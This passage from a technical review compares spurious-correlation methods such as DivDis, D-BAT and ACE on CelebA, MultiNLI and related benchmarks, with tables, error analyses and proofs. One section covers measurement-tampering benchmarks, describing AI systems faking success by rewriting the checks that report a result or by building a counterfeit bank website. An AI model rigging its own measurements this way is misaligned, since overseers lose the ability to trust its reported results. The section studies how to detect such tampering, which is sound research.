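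Judging by AutoBackSwap's 92%, DivDis's better head still appears to fall about 10 points short of what a pretrained network can learn from the same 4,555 labeled images. AutoBackSwap reaches that score by assuming that the shortcut is in the background and that a person can outline the foreground. DivDis needs neither assumption, so it also applies where the shortcut and the intended feature occupy the same pixels.

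## CelebA

CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, labeled for 40 attributes such as "smiling" and "wavy hair". In the standard task, a classifier has to tell blond people from everyone else, and the shortcut is gender. Pasting the subject onto a new background worked well on Waterbirds, but it wouldn't help here, because the cues to gender are in the face and often in the hair itself.

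Luo and colleagues list the size of each group.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 | 44.0% |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 | 41.1% |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 | 14.1% |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 | 0.9% |

Blond men are by far the rarest group. Unlike Waterbirds, CelebA has no balanced validation or test set, and blond men make up about 0.9% of each split. Since they are usually the worst group, a method's worst-group accuracy depends on 180 test images. For a score of 55%, the standard error is

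$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55\times 0.45}{180}}\approx 0.037,$$

or 3.7 points, compared with 2.0 points for the same score on the 642 waterbirds on land. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 62%. The error shrinks to 2.3 points for a score of 89%. Tuning is just as noisy, because the validation set has only 182 blond men.

### DivDis on the standard task

Lee and colleagues compare DivDis with the same three methods as on Waterbirds. The numbers in brackets are the scores converted to the number of blond men classified correctly, out of 180.

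| Method | Tuned on worst group | Tuned on average |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 64.4% (116) | 36.1% (65) |
| LfF | 77.2% (139) | 24.4% (44) |
| JTT | 81.1% (146) | 40.6% (73) |
| DivDis | 55.0% (99) | 55.0% (99) |

All eight scores correspond to whole numbers of men, which suggests that each comes from a single run with blond men as the worst group.

When group labels are available for tuning, DivDis comes last on CelebA, 26 points behind JTT. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large. On Waterbirds, the gap was only 1.1 points. Without group labels, DivDis comes first on CelebA, 14 points ahead of JTT, but it still misclassifies 45% of the blond men.

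The two DivDis scores are probably identical because both tuning rules choose the same settings. Lee and colleagues tried nine combinations of the two penalty weights on CelebA, running each three times. Ranking the combinations by average accuracy on source data gives the same order as ranking by worst-group accuracy on target data, which ranged from 28.3% to 53.7%. A user could therefore find the best of these settings without group labels, but even those settings don't work well.

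(The average accuracy of the best combination on target data was 84.5%. A classifier that always outputs "not blond" would get 86.7% of the test images right, so the published average probably counts the four groups equally. In that case, DivDis averaged about 95% on the other three groups, and its problem was almost entirely with blond men.)

### Why the standard task suits DivDis badly

The group sizes may explain this. On Waterbirds, a classifier that uses only the background gets 95% of the training images right. In CelebA, gender alone is a much poorer guide to hair color, since most of the women aren't blond either. The table shows how four simple rules would do.

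| Rule for answering "blond" | Training images correct | Blond men correct |
|---|---|---|
| The person is a woman | 55.1% | 0% |
| Never | 85.1% | 0% |
| The person is a blond woman | 99.1% | 0% |
| The person has blond hair | 100% | 100% |

The third rule, which combines hair color with gender, is a shortcut that fits the training data almost perfectly but fails on every blond man.

DivDis needs two heads that fit the source data and give independent answers on the target data. With the test set's proportions, a perfect hair head and a perfect gender head would have a mutual information of only 0.04, so the penalty would be small. But the gender head would get 45% of the training labels wrong, and the source loss rules that out. A hair head and a "blond woman" head would both fit the source data, but their mutual information would be 0.34, close to the 0.39 for two identical hair heads,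 because the two heads disagree only on the 0.9% of images that show blond men. The disagreement penalty therefore does little to push the network toward this pair.

This is an inference from the group sizes, and Lee and colleagues didn't test it. It fits their warning about data that only one classifier can fit well. It would also explain why DivDis scores only about 10 points above ordinary training, which scores 44.6% according to Luo and colleagues.

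### Group-robust scores near 89%

Group-robust methods do much better because they can give the 1,387 blond men more weight. The table combines the scores that Luo and colleagues collected with results from Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*. Their method, RCSV, adds a penalty on differences in loss between people with the same hair color but different genders. On CelebA, the penalty is

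$$\hat p_{\text{blond}}\,\big|\bar\ell_{\text{blond men}}-\bar\ell_{\text{blond women}}\big|+\hat p_{\text{other}}\,\big|\bar\ell_{\text{other men}}-\bar\ell_{\text{other women}}\big|,$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of training images with that hair color and $\bar\ell$ is a group's average loss. A network that recognizes blond women but misses blond men incurs a large penalty, even though blond men barely affect the overall average loss. RCSV-U is a version for users without gender labels. It replaces each difference with the gap between the largest and smallest loss among people with the same hair color.

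| Method | Use of gender labels | Luo and colleagues | Yi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 44.6 ± 0.3 | – |
| ERM with balanced classes | None in training | – | 62.2 |
| RCSV-U | None in training | – | 76.9 |
| MaskTune | None | 78.0 ± 1.2 | – |
| SAGE | None | 85.7 ± 0.3 | – |
| DFR | Last layer and tuning | 88.3 ± 1.1 | – |
| CnC | Tuning | 88.8 ± 0.9 | – |
| Group DRO | Training and tuning | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 88.3 |
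| RCSV | Training | – | 91.8 |

DFR, CnC and Group DRO all score between 88% and 89%, about 33 points above DivDis. DivDis no longer leads the methods that use no group labels, since SAGE scores 31 points higher.

Sampling blond and non-blond people equally often gives 62.2%, 7 points above DivDis. The two scores come from different papers, and sampling error could account for much of the gap, so this doesn't prove that balanced sampling is better. But it is much simpler and needs neither a second head nor target data.

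Yi and colleagues also report accuracy for each group. The balanced network classifies 97.5% of non-blond men correctly but only 62.2% of blond men, so it labels men "not blond" too often. Its accuracy on both groups of women is about 91%. RCSV scores between 91.8% and 94.0% on all four groups. It classifies about six more blond men correctly than Group DRO does, which is weak evidence that RCSV is the better method.

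The scarcity of blond men can hurt group-robust methods too. Luo and colleagues ran DFR with a single balanced set of 728 validation images, 182 from each group, and got 62.8% worst-group accuracy. Standard DFR reaches 88.3%, partly because it uses many random subsets instead of one and adds a penalty that favors using few features. When they replaced the 728 real images with 564 generated ones, the single-set version scored 82.6%. They attribute the gain partly to the variety of the generated set, which also balances visual subtypes within each group.

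### Four tasks with complete correlation

Lee and colleagues didn't use hair color and gender for their complete-correlation experiments. The usual method of keeping only the majority groups would have failed on that pair because the two largest groups both consist of people who aren't blond, though that may not be why they avoided it. They built four new tasks from other attributes and again removed the two mismatched groups from the source data in each. The scores are worst-group accuracies.

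| Task | Intended feature | Shortcut | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-CC-1 | Mouth slightly open | Wearing lipstick | 57.0 ± 5.8 | 59.3 ± 2.6 | 85.6 ± 1.1 |
| CelebA-CC-2 | Attractive | Smiling | 41.1 ± 2.6 | 61.3 ± 2.3 | 68.5 ± 1.7 |
| CelebA-CC-3 | Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9 ± 2.6 | 83.7 ± 0.8 | 67.1 ± 1.9 |
| CelebA-CC-4 | Heavy makeup | Big lips | 23.0 ± 1.4 | 21.7 ± 1.5 | 73.5 ± 2.6 |

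DivDis does best on three of the four. Its success with open mouths and lipstick is the most informative result because both features involve the lips. This is direct evidence that DivDis can separate features in the same part of an image, where heat maps and foreground outlines would be little help.

The margin on "attractive" is much smaller. Attractiveness is a matter of opinion, so even a network trained without a shortcut would probably mispredict many of the labels. DivDis averages 79.5% on this task and 90.8% on open mouths, which is consistent with a low limit on achievable accuracy for "attractive".

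The label-proportion penalty matters on only two of the four tasks. Removing it lowers worst-group accuracy by 5.1 points on wavy hair and 6.1 on heavy makeup, and raises the scores on the other two tasks by less than a point.

### Wavy hair and high cheekbones

On the wavy-hair task, DivDis scores 16.6 points below Group DRO and 4.8 below ordinary training (ERM). Its average accuracy is also lower, at 80.6% compared with 88.2% for Group DRO and 87.0% for ERM.

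A classifier that used only cheekbones would score 0%, but ERM reaches 71.9%, so it must rely mostly on the hair. Wavy hair covers a large area and has a distinctive texture, while high cheekbones are subtle. Unlike in the other tasks, the intended feature here is probably the easier one to learn, so simplicity bias favors learning it.

The other tasks fit this reading. DivDis gains most over ERM on heavy makeup (50.5 points), where ERM scores lowest, and gains 27 to 29 points on the two tasks where ERM's scores are in between. Part of this pattern is unavoidable because a low ERM score leaves more room for improvement. Four tasks are also too few to establish a rule.

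DivDis still does surprisingly worse than ERM. If one head used the hair and the other the cheekbones, selection should pick the hair head, and the score should be about the same as ERM's. Lee and colleagues don't analyze the loss, so the following explanation is an inference. Because the two DivDis heads train together, nothing keeps one of them at the solution that ordinary training would find. If wavy hair and high cheekbones tend to occur in the same people in the target data, two accurate heads won't give independent answers, and the network can lower the penalty by making one or both less accurate. D-BAT should be less vulnerable, because its first model gets ordinary training and remains available for selection.

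A user of DivDis could guard against this case by also training an ordinary network and including it among the candidates. They could then use the labels that choose between the heads to check whether ordinary training was better. This would take one extra training run. If the selection had worked, the wavy-hair score would have risen from 67.1% to about 72%.

It wouldn't have closed the gap with Group DRO. As on Waterbirds-CC, Group DRO can only balance the two classes, so its 11.8-point gain over ERM must come from that balancing or from other differences in training, such as stronger regularization. Some of DivDis's deficit may have the same cause, unrelated to diversity. Training its heads on balanced classes would be a simple test.

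### The misplaced JTT scores

The table of the four tasks leaves out JTT because Lee and colleagues give conflicting scores for it in two tables. One covers Waterbirds-CC, the first two CelebA tasks and MultiNLI-CC, a language task, and the other covers all four CelebA tasks. For the two CelebA tasks they share, the tables give the same scores for ERM, Group DRO and DivDis but different scores for JTT.

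| Task | JTT in the table with Waterbirds | JTT in the table of CelebA tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | 26.5 ± 1.4 | – |
| CelebA-CC-1 | 51.2 ± 5.4 | 26.5 ± 1.4 |
| CelebA-CC-2 | 59.8 ± 1.1 | 51.2 ± 5.4 |
| CelebA-CC-3 | – | 34.0 ± 10.2 |
| CelebA-CC-4 | – | 49.3 ± 8.2 |

The Waterbirds-CC score reappears under CelebA-CC-1, and the CelebA-CC-1 score under CelebA-CC-2. The average accuracies are shifted in the same way. Someone probably copied the first two JTT entries from a table that begins with Waterbirds into one that begins with CelebA. The shift doesn't continue through the row, or CelebA-CC-3 would show 59.8%. The 2023 conference version contains the same mismatch.

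The table with Waterbirds seems correct, because it gives JTT an average of 71.4% on CelebA-CC-1, close to ERM's 70.9% and Group DRO's 71.6%. The other table gives JTT 44.6%, more than 26 points below both. The low JTT score on Waterbirds-CC therefore probably belongs to that dataset.

With this correction, DivDis's lead over JTT shrinks from 59 points to 34 on open mouths, and from 17 to 9 on attractiveness. The ranking stays the same because Group DRO is the strongest rival on both tasks. The last two JTT scores appear in only one table, so they can't be checked against another. The 49.3% score on heavy makeup matters most because it makes JTT the strongest rival there and reduces DivDis's lead from about 50 points to 24.

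### Another dataset with the same name

Daniels and colleagues also report results on "CelebA-CC", but they use a different task. They return to hair color and gender, with only blond women and dark-haired men in the source data. Their scores can't be compared with scores on any of Lee and colleagues' four tasks, even for the same method.

It is also much further from the standard task than Waterbirds-CC is from standard Waterbirds. Applying the change to the standard training set removes 73,016 images, or 45%, compared with 5% for Waterbirds. Nearly all of them show women who aren't blond, the largest group in the original data. Without these images, gender perfectly predicts the label, which removes the obstacle that DivDis probably faced on the standard task.

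Daniels and colleagues plot their CelebA results as curves over five mix rates, with three runs at each, and don't tabulate them. ACE 0.5 had roughly the best worst-group accuracy throughout. DivDis was more accurate on hair color than on gender, although both features fit the source data equally well and ERM preferred gender. This imbalance helps when the goal is to classify hair color.

Worst-group accuracy is especially hard to improve on this dataset because the target data contain so few blond men. At a mix rate of about 50%, 49% of the target images show dark-haired women and 1% show blond men, so a batch of 64 contains less than one blond man on average. Daniels and colleagues kept the ratio between these two groups the same at every mix rate.

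A "blond woman" head paired with a gender head would therefore satisfy the ACE loss almost as well as a true hair head. It would fit all the source data, disagree with the gender head on every dark-haired woman, and classify about 99% of the target images correctly, even though it would misclassify every blond man. High average accuracy for hair color on this dataset is thus weak evidence that a head has learned hair color independently of gender.

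## MultiNLI and measurement tampering

All the scores so far come from image benchmarks. Lee et al. and Daniels et al. also tested their methods on text, where a person can't choose between two heads by looking at image heat maps.

MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding what one sentence implies about another. Each pair consists of a premise and a hypothesis. The label is *entailment* if the premise guarantees the hypothesis, *contradiction* if the premise rules it out, and *neutral* if the premise does neither. For example, the premise "The museum opens every day of the year" guarantees the hypothesis "The museum never closes for holidays", so the label for that pair is *entailment*.

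The shortcut is the presence of a negation word (nobody, no, never or nothing) in the hypothesis, because most hypotheses with these words are contradictions. A classifier that relied on "never" would get the museum example wrong. The group sizes below come from *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026). (Its table numbers the groups instead of naming them. The names here follow from Lee and colleagues, who give 1,521 as the size of the smallest group, entailment with negation.)

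| Group | Training | Validation | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 22,814 | 27.9% |
| Contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 4,634 | 5.4% |
| Entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 26,949 | 32.7% |
| Entailment, negation | 1,521 | 613 | 0.7% |
| Neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 26,655 | 32.3% |
| Neutral, negation | 1,992 | 797 | 1.0% |

In the training data, 76% of hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions. But only 16% of contradictions contain a negation word, and 93% of all hypotheses contain none. A classifier therefore has to use something else for most of the data, which makes negation a much less complete shortcut than the background in Waterbirds.

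Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI measures only reliance on negation, and a model that doesn't rely on negation may use another shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a small language model trained and tested on only the hypotheses in SNLI, a similar dataset, labeled 61.6% of the pairs correctly, compared with 33.3% for always choosing the same label.

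### MultiNLI-CC

Lee and colleagues kept only the "majority groups" in the source data, as they did for Waterbirds-CC. They don't list these groups, so it is unclear which ones they removed. They may have removed only the two smallest, so that every remaining hypothesis with a negation word is a contradiction. Or they may also have removed the 57,498 contradictions without a negation word, so that every remaining contradiction also contains one.

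| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| ERM | 22.8 ± 2.5% | 53.2 ± 1.5% |
| Group DRO | 39.8 ± 1.4% | 79.1 ± 3.4% |
| JTT | 40.5 ± 2.3% | 80.0 ± 4.0% |
| DivDis without the label-proportion penalty | 67.6 ± 4.0% | 80.3 ± 0.6% |
| DivDis | 71.5 ± 2.5% | 79.9 ± 1.2% |

DivDis and JTT have almost the same average accuracy, but DivDis is 31 points better on the worst group. The whole difference must come from the rare groups. Entailment and neutral with negation together make up 1.7% of the validation set, so if the test set has similar proportions, a 31-point gain on both would add only about 0.5 points to the average. JTT's worst group can't plausibly be the contradictions without negation, which are 28% of the data. If its accuracy there were 40.5%, JTT would need about 95% on everything else to average 80%, and networks trained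 on the full dataset average only about 81%.

The ERM row is harder to explain, because an average of 53.2% means that the network also got nearly half the common examples wrong. This could happen if the training data had no contradictions without a negation word, but then the averages near 80% for JTT and Group DRO would be surprising. A classifier that output "contradiction" only when it found a negation word could average at most 71%. The JTT and Group DRO averages fit the version that removes only the two smallest groups. The description by Daniels and colleagues also fits that version, since they list the removal of contradictions without negation as one of their own changes to the dataset. The ERM network may have had different training data or too little training, so the 31-point lead over JTT is a better measure of what DivDis adds than the 49-point lead over ERM.

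### A much larger diversity weight

Lee and colleagues set the weight on DivDis's mutual-information penalty to 1,000 for MultiNLI-CC, compared with 10 for Waterbirds-CC and the four CelebA-CC tasks. Daniels and colleagues tuned DivDis separately on a different version of MultiNLI and also used a much larger weight there (64) than on their other five datasets (1 to 6). Their weights for ACE and D-BAT on MultiNLI were within the range they used elsewhere, so the need for a large weight seems specific to DivDis.

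If the source data lack only the two smallest groups, both heads still have to tell entailment, neutral and contradiction apart on hypotheses without negation. A correct head and a head misled by negation would then disagree on only 1.7% of the target data. With the validation set's proportions, their mutual information is about 1.02, compared with 1.10 for two identical correct heads. Learning the right pair of classifiers therefore barely lowers the penalty, so the penalty may need a huge weight to have any effect. This explanation is only an inference, and it doesn't account for why a similarly small difference probably hurt DivDis on standard CelebA.

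Either way, a user can't reuse the weight from image tasks. Lee and colleagues' evidence that tuning by source accuracy works well enough comes from standard Waterbirds and CelebA. When the source data contain no counterexamples, two heads that both follow the shortcut can also have high source accuracy, so a user might not notice that the weight is far too small.

### ACE's two-class version

Daniels and colleagues merged entailment and neutral into one class and kept only contradictions with negation and non-contradictions without it. Applying this filter to the standard training set leaves 11,158 contradictions and 134,006 non-contradictions. Negation predicts every source label, so a head can fit the source data without comparing the two sentences. Chance is 50% instead of 33.3%, and the classifier no longer has to separate entailment from neutral, so scores on this version can't be compared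 with the 71.5% for DivDis on MultiNLI-CC.

They trained BERT, a 2018 language model, and again show the results only as curves over the mix rates. ACE 0.5 had roughly the best worst-group accuracy, as it did on their versions of Waterbirds and CelebA.

The worst-group curve is the one to look at because, as on their CelebA task, high average accuracy would prove little. At a mix rate of 50%, 47% of the target examples are contradictions without negation and only 3% are non-contradictions with it. A head could output "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis either contradicts the premise or contains a negation word. It would fit all the source data, disagree with a pure negation head on 47% of the target data and get 97% of the target data right. But it would get every non-contradiction with a negation word wrong, including the museum example.

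### Group-robust scores on standard MultiNLI

With the counterexamples left in, group-robust methods can learn from 3,513 entailment or neutral examples that contain negation. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduce SCER and compare it with many other methods.

SCER averages the network's internal features over each group. The difference between groups with the same label but a different shortcut value gives a *spurious direction*, $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$, and the difference between groups with different labels but the same shortcut value gives a *core direction*, $\Delta_{\text{core}}$. The training loss is

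$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{wge}}+\lambda_{\text{spur}}\,\text{cor}(\beta,\Delta_{\text{spur}})\,\|\Delta_{\text{spur}}\|_\Sigma-\lambda_{\text{core}}\,\text{cor}(\beta,\Delta_{\text{core}})\,\|\Delta_{\text{core}}\|_\Sigma,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{wge}}$ is a worst-group loss like that of Group DRO, $\beta$ the weights of the last layer, and $\|\cdot\|_\Sigma$ a length that takes account of how the features vary. The loss falls when the last layer relies less on the spurious direction and more on the core direction.

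*UNMASK* (2026) reports scores from another set of runs with BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind. All numbers in the table are worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Park and colleagues, BERT | *UNMASK*, BERT | *UNMASK*, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.8 ± 0.5 | 62.1 ± 4.1 | 71.3 ± 5.0 |
| DFR | 68.5 ± 0.2 | 37.9 ± 8.1 | 70.9 ± 3.5 |
| JTT | 69.1 ± 0.1 | 62.5 ± 3.7 | 70.1 ± 5.0 |
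| Group DRO | 76.0 ± 0.7 | – | – |
| SCER | 76.8 ± 0.5 | 73.9 ± 1.7 | 77.0 ± 2.0 |

The methods' scores are much closer together on MultiNLI than on Waterbirds or CelebA. In Park and colleagues' comparison, SCER beats ERM by only 10 points, and JTT and DFR by about 2. All of these methods, including ERM, benefited from group labels, because Park and colleagues chose each method's settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy.

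The *UNMASK* scores are less precise because they come from MultiNLI's development set, where the hardest group, neutral with negation, has 87 examples. At an accuracy of 74%, the standard error is 4.7 points. With RoBERTa, three methods tied at 77.01% because each got an average of 67 of the 87 right. Even so, switching from BERT to RoBERTa raises the ERM score by 9 points, which is about as large as SCER's lead over ERM in the first column.

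Group DRO's score depends on the setup too. Park and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark paper, *Change is Hard* (2023), as the source of their 76.0%, but another table in that paper gives Group DRO 69.3%, almost the same as ERM's 69.5%. The lower score probably comes from a setting without group labels for training, where Group DRO could only balance the three classes, which are already nearly equal in size.

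Neither Lee and colleagues nor Daniels and colleagues report a score on standard MultiNLI, so there is no direct comparison for DivDis or ACE. DivDis scored 71.5% on MultiNLI-CC. This is higher than Park and colleagues' scores for ERM, DFR and JTT, all of which could learn from the counterexamples, but lower than their scores for Group DRO and SCER. It is a good result for DivDis, though the networks and training setups may differ enough to explain a gap of a few points.

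### Telling real successes from faked ones

Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE and DivDis on a problem in which the shortcut is a set of measurements. A developer who trains an AI system on a difficult task may have to judge its success by indirect checks, such as whether its code passes a set of tests. The system could then learn to rig the checks. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four text datasets for studying how to detect this.

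Each dataset has a *trusted* part, in which the measurements are always correct, and an *untrusted* part, in which they may not be. An untrusted example with all its measurements positive is either a real success or a fake one, and the detector has to tell which. The score is AUROC, the probability that a random real success gets a higher score than a random fake. (This is the same ranking measure as the AUC for chest X-rays, and chance is 0.5.)

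The trusted part therefore plays the role of source data with complete correlation. The intended feature is whether the outcome really happened, and the shortcut is whether all the measurements are positive. The untrusted part serves as the unlabeled target data. Daniels and colleagues used two of the four datasets:

- **Diamond in a Vault** consists of short Python programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a vault that starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In one fake success, the robber removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the functions that report shine and print the description. The network is CodeGen-350M, a small model trained on code.
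- **Generated Stories** consists of stories by GPT-4 about an AI system that has to earn a certain profit by a deadline. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find on the bank's website, by calling the bank and in the transaction records. In one fake success, the system builds a counterfeit bank website. The network is Pythia-1B, a small general language model.

Rigged measurements can make a failure look like a success, but a real success almost always has positive measurements. So when the two heads disagree, the one that tracks measurements should output "yes" and the one that tracks real success should output "no". Daniels and colleagues restricted ACE's loss to that pattern. This also makes it possible to choose the right head without target labels, since it is the one that outputs "no". They used ACE 0.1, whose bound matches the share of fake successes in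 the untrusted data, about 10%.

The strongest competing method is *probing for evidence of tampering*, from Roger and colleagues. It takes a network trained to predict the measurements and fits a linear classifier on its internal features to separate trusted examples from untrusted examples whose measurements conflict. Measurements often conflict because someone tampered with only some of them, and the classifier can learn to recognize signs of tampering that also appear when all of them were tampered with.

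Over eight runs, probing had the highest AUROC on both datasets, at 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. ACE came within 0.01 of probing on Diamond in a Vault. It trailed by more on Generated Stories but scored well above two simple baselines, one trained only on the trusted data and the other trained to predict the measurements. DivDis beat both baselines on both datasets but scored below ACE, especially on Generated Stories.

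DivDis may score lower partly because the outcome and the measurements are far from independent. In the untrusted training data for Diamond in a Vault, 40% of examples are real successes, 10% are fakes and the rest have at least one negative measurement. The correct pair of heads has a mutual information of about 0.42, so the DivDis penalty pushes the heads away from that solution.

Daniels and colleagues warn against comparing their scores directly with those published earlier. Roger and colleagues had reported about 0.95 and 0.86 for probing, but when Daniels and colleagues re-ran it, it scored 0.10 higher on Generated Stories. They suspect small differences in the network that predicts the measurements, caused by its random starting weights and the order of its training data, but they don't rule out a more important difference. Comparing ACE's new score with the old 0.86 would make ACE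 look much better relative to probing than it does when both are run in the same experiment.

ACE's main advantage is that its loss doesn't use the measurements on the untrusted data, whereas probing needs several measurements per example and cases where they conflict. If ACE's network started from the measurement predictor, though, it still benefited from those measurements indirectly. Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE could therefore be useful against a system skilled enough never to leave traces of a failed attempt. The two datasets they didn't use would be a natural test of this idea, because Roger and colleagues list the absence of such traces as a limitation of both. In one of them, the task is to tell whether a program is correct or merely passes its tests, and none of Roger and colleagues' detection methods beat the simplest baselines on it.

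## How the unlabeled data changes the scores

The scores of DivDis, D-BAT and ACE depend on the unlabeled data as well as on the method. In most of the benchmarks above, the shortcut and the intended feature predict different labels on about half the target inputs. Unlabeled data gathered in the ordinary way might contain far fewer of these *mismatched* inputs. For instance, if new bird photographs had the same mixture as the standard Waterbirds training set, only 5% would be mismatched.

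### What each penalty costs the correct pair

Suppose there are 1,000 target inputs and two features that each give the answer 1 on half of them. At a mix rate of 10%, the features differ on 100 inputs, 50 in each direction. If training works as intended, one head follows the first feature perfectly and the other follows the second.

For balanced features, the mutual information of this pair, in bits, is

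$$1+r\log_2 r+(1-r)\log_2(1-r),$$

which is 0.53 when $r=0.1$. (One bit equals the 0.69 given earlier for two identical background heads.) DivDis therefore penalizes the correct answer. D-BAT penalizes all 900 inputs on which the heads agree. ACE 0.1, which assumes a mix rate of at least 10%, selects the 50 clearest disagreements in each direction. All of them are real, so its loss is zero.

| Penalty on the correct pair | Mix rate 10% | Mix rate 50% | Mix rate 100% |
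|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis: mutual information | 0.53 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| D-BAT: share of target inputs penalized | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| ACE 0.1: share of selected inputs where the heads really agree | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ACE 0.5: share of selected inputs where the heads really agree | 80% | 0% | 0% |

At a mix rate of 100%, the two features are exact opposites on the target data, and DivDis penalizes the correct pair as heavily as two copies of the shortcut. ACE 0.5 has trouble at a mix rate of 10% because it selects 250 inputs for each direction of disagreement when only 50 exist.

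A penalty on the correct pair of heads does harm only if another pair has a lower total loss. At a mix rate of 10%, two heads with balanced outputs can reduce the DivDis penalty to zero only by disagreeing on 500 inputs. Only 100 inputs are mismatched, so at least 400 of the disagreements must be on inputs that resemble the source data. The heads could disagree on these by getting source labels wrong, which raises the source loss, or by using some irrelevant difference between source and target inputs, which does not.

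### When the correct pair minimizes the penalty

Daniels and colleagues generalize this example using a *proper scoring rule*, a loss that the true answer minimizes. The condition is $S(q,q)\le S(p,q)$, where $q$ is the predictions of the correct pair and $p$ is those of any other pair. They prove one proposition about each penalty, and each proposition covers only the case of two heads.

The DivDis penalty is proper at only one mix rate. Let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of target inputs on which the two features give the answer 1. Then

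$$r=a(1-b)+b(1-a)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(C_1,C_2).$$

Mutual information is zero only when the features are independent. Two yes-or-no features are independent exactly when their covariance is zero, so the correct pair has no penalty only when $r=a(1-b)+b(1-a)$. At any other mix rate, a pair of independent heads would have a lower penalty than the correct pair.

The right mix rate for DivDis is 50% if either feature is balanced, as the background is in the Waterbirds validation set, but it can differ if both are imbalanced. Daniels and colleagues calculated the right rate for their CelebA task, where blond men are scarce at every mix rate. When the actual mix rate was 50%, the features would have needed a rate of 59% to be independent. The actual and required rates matched at about 75%, so that rate suits DivDis on this dataset.

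The D-BAT penalty is proper only at a mix rate of 100%. It reaches zero only if the heads disagree on every target input, and the correct pair does this only if every input is mismatched. This requirement follows from the way Pagliardini and colleagues derived the method. They wanted to limit the target error of the first model, $h_1$, without knowing the true target labels $h_{\text{ood}}$. If at least one classifier is right on both source and target, then

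$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}}(h_1,h_{\text{ood}})\le\max_{h_2\in\mathcal{H}^{*}_t}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}}(h_1,h_2),$$

where $\mathcal{H}^{*}_t$ is the set of classifiers that fit the source data best. D-BAT looks for the $h_2$ on the right-hand side, which contradicts $h_1$ as much as the source data allow. This is the worst case for $h_1$, and it coincides with the truth only if $h_1$ is as wrong as it could be.

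ACE's loss is proper whenever the assumed bound for each direction of disagreement is no higher than the true rate. The correct pair ranks the real disagreements above all other inputs, so the selected inputs are all real disagreements and the loss is zero. If a bound is too high, the selection must include inputs without that disagreement, which gives the correct pair a positive loss.

The proof treats the target data as one set, but Daniels and colleagues train on batches of 64 target inputs. With balanced features, ACE 0.1 selects three inputs per batch for each direction. At a true mix rate of 10%, about 37% of batches contain fewer than three inputs of a given direction. The loss therefore sometimes penalizes the correct pair even when the bound is right.

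Daniels and colleagues point out that being proper is also a weak guarantee. Ordinary training ignores the target data, so every pair that fits the source has the same loss, which makes the loss trivially proper. ACE has a milder form of this problem when the bound is far too low. At a true mix rate of 100%, a pair of heads that disagreed on only 100 of the 1,000 inputs would still have zero loss under ACE 0.1, although one head would be wrong about 90% of the time.

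### Two lines in a plane

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, by Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, derives what DivDis and D-BAT would learn at different mix rates in a simple case. The case is the plane described earlier, where the source points fill two opposite quadrants and both a horizontal and a vertical line separate the classes. All classifiers are straight lines through the center. The vertical line is correct, and the first classifier has already learned the horizontal one. Benoit and colleagues train the DivDis classifiers one after another, as D-BAT does, to isolate the effect of the penalty. They call this version DivDis-Seq.

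In their Proposition 1, DivDis-Seq finds the vertical line at a mix rate of 50% and a diagonal line at 100%. D-BAT finds the vertical line at 100%, but at 50% it finds the horizontal line with its labels swapped, which misclassifies every source point.

For DivDis-Seq, the second classifier has to agree with the first on half the unlabeled points. In terms of the mix rate $r$, their formula puts its line at an angle of

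$$\theta=\arctan\!\left(2-\frac1r\right)$$

from the vertical, for $r$ between 0.5 and 1. The tilt is 0° at a mix rate of 50%, 34° at 75% and 45° at 100%. Since the second classifier contradicts the first on only half of all the points, it gets a share $1/(2r)$ of the mismatched points right. That is all of them at 50%, two-thirds at 75%, and half at 100%, no better than guessing.

For D-BAT at a mix rate of 100%, both the vertical line and the swapped horizontal line disagree with the first classifier on every unlabeled point, but the source labels rule out the swapped line. Once the unlabeled data also includes matched points, only the swapped line disagrees with the first classifier on all of them. Benoit and colleagues assume that classifiers are always fully certain, so any agreement makes D-BAT's penalty infinite. They conclude that D-BAT switches to the swapped line regardless of the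 source loss. This conclusion is less secure than their argument for DivDis-Seq, because under cross-entropy the swapped line's source loss is also infinite.

In experiments with 500 labeled and 5,000 unlabeled points, the classifiers were less certain, and D-BAT's line turned gradually toward the swapped one as the mix rate fell from 100% to 50%. A small neural network showed the same overall pattern. Benoit and colleagues offer no proof for ordinary DivDis, whose heads affect each other during training. In their experiments, however, it also found the correct line at 50% but not at 100%.

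### Dominoes and faces at different mix rates

Benoit and colleagues then varied the mix rate on both kinds of domino, digits with vehicles and digits with clothing. The two features were completely correlated in the source data, the test data were balanced, and an oracle chose the better head. As the theory predicted, D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 100%, and DivDis and DivDis-Seq did best at 50%. At other mix rates, accuracy was up to 30 points lower. All three methods approached chance as the mix rate neared zero, since no method can separate two features that always agree.

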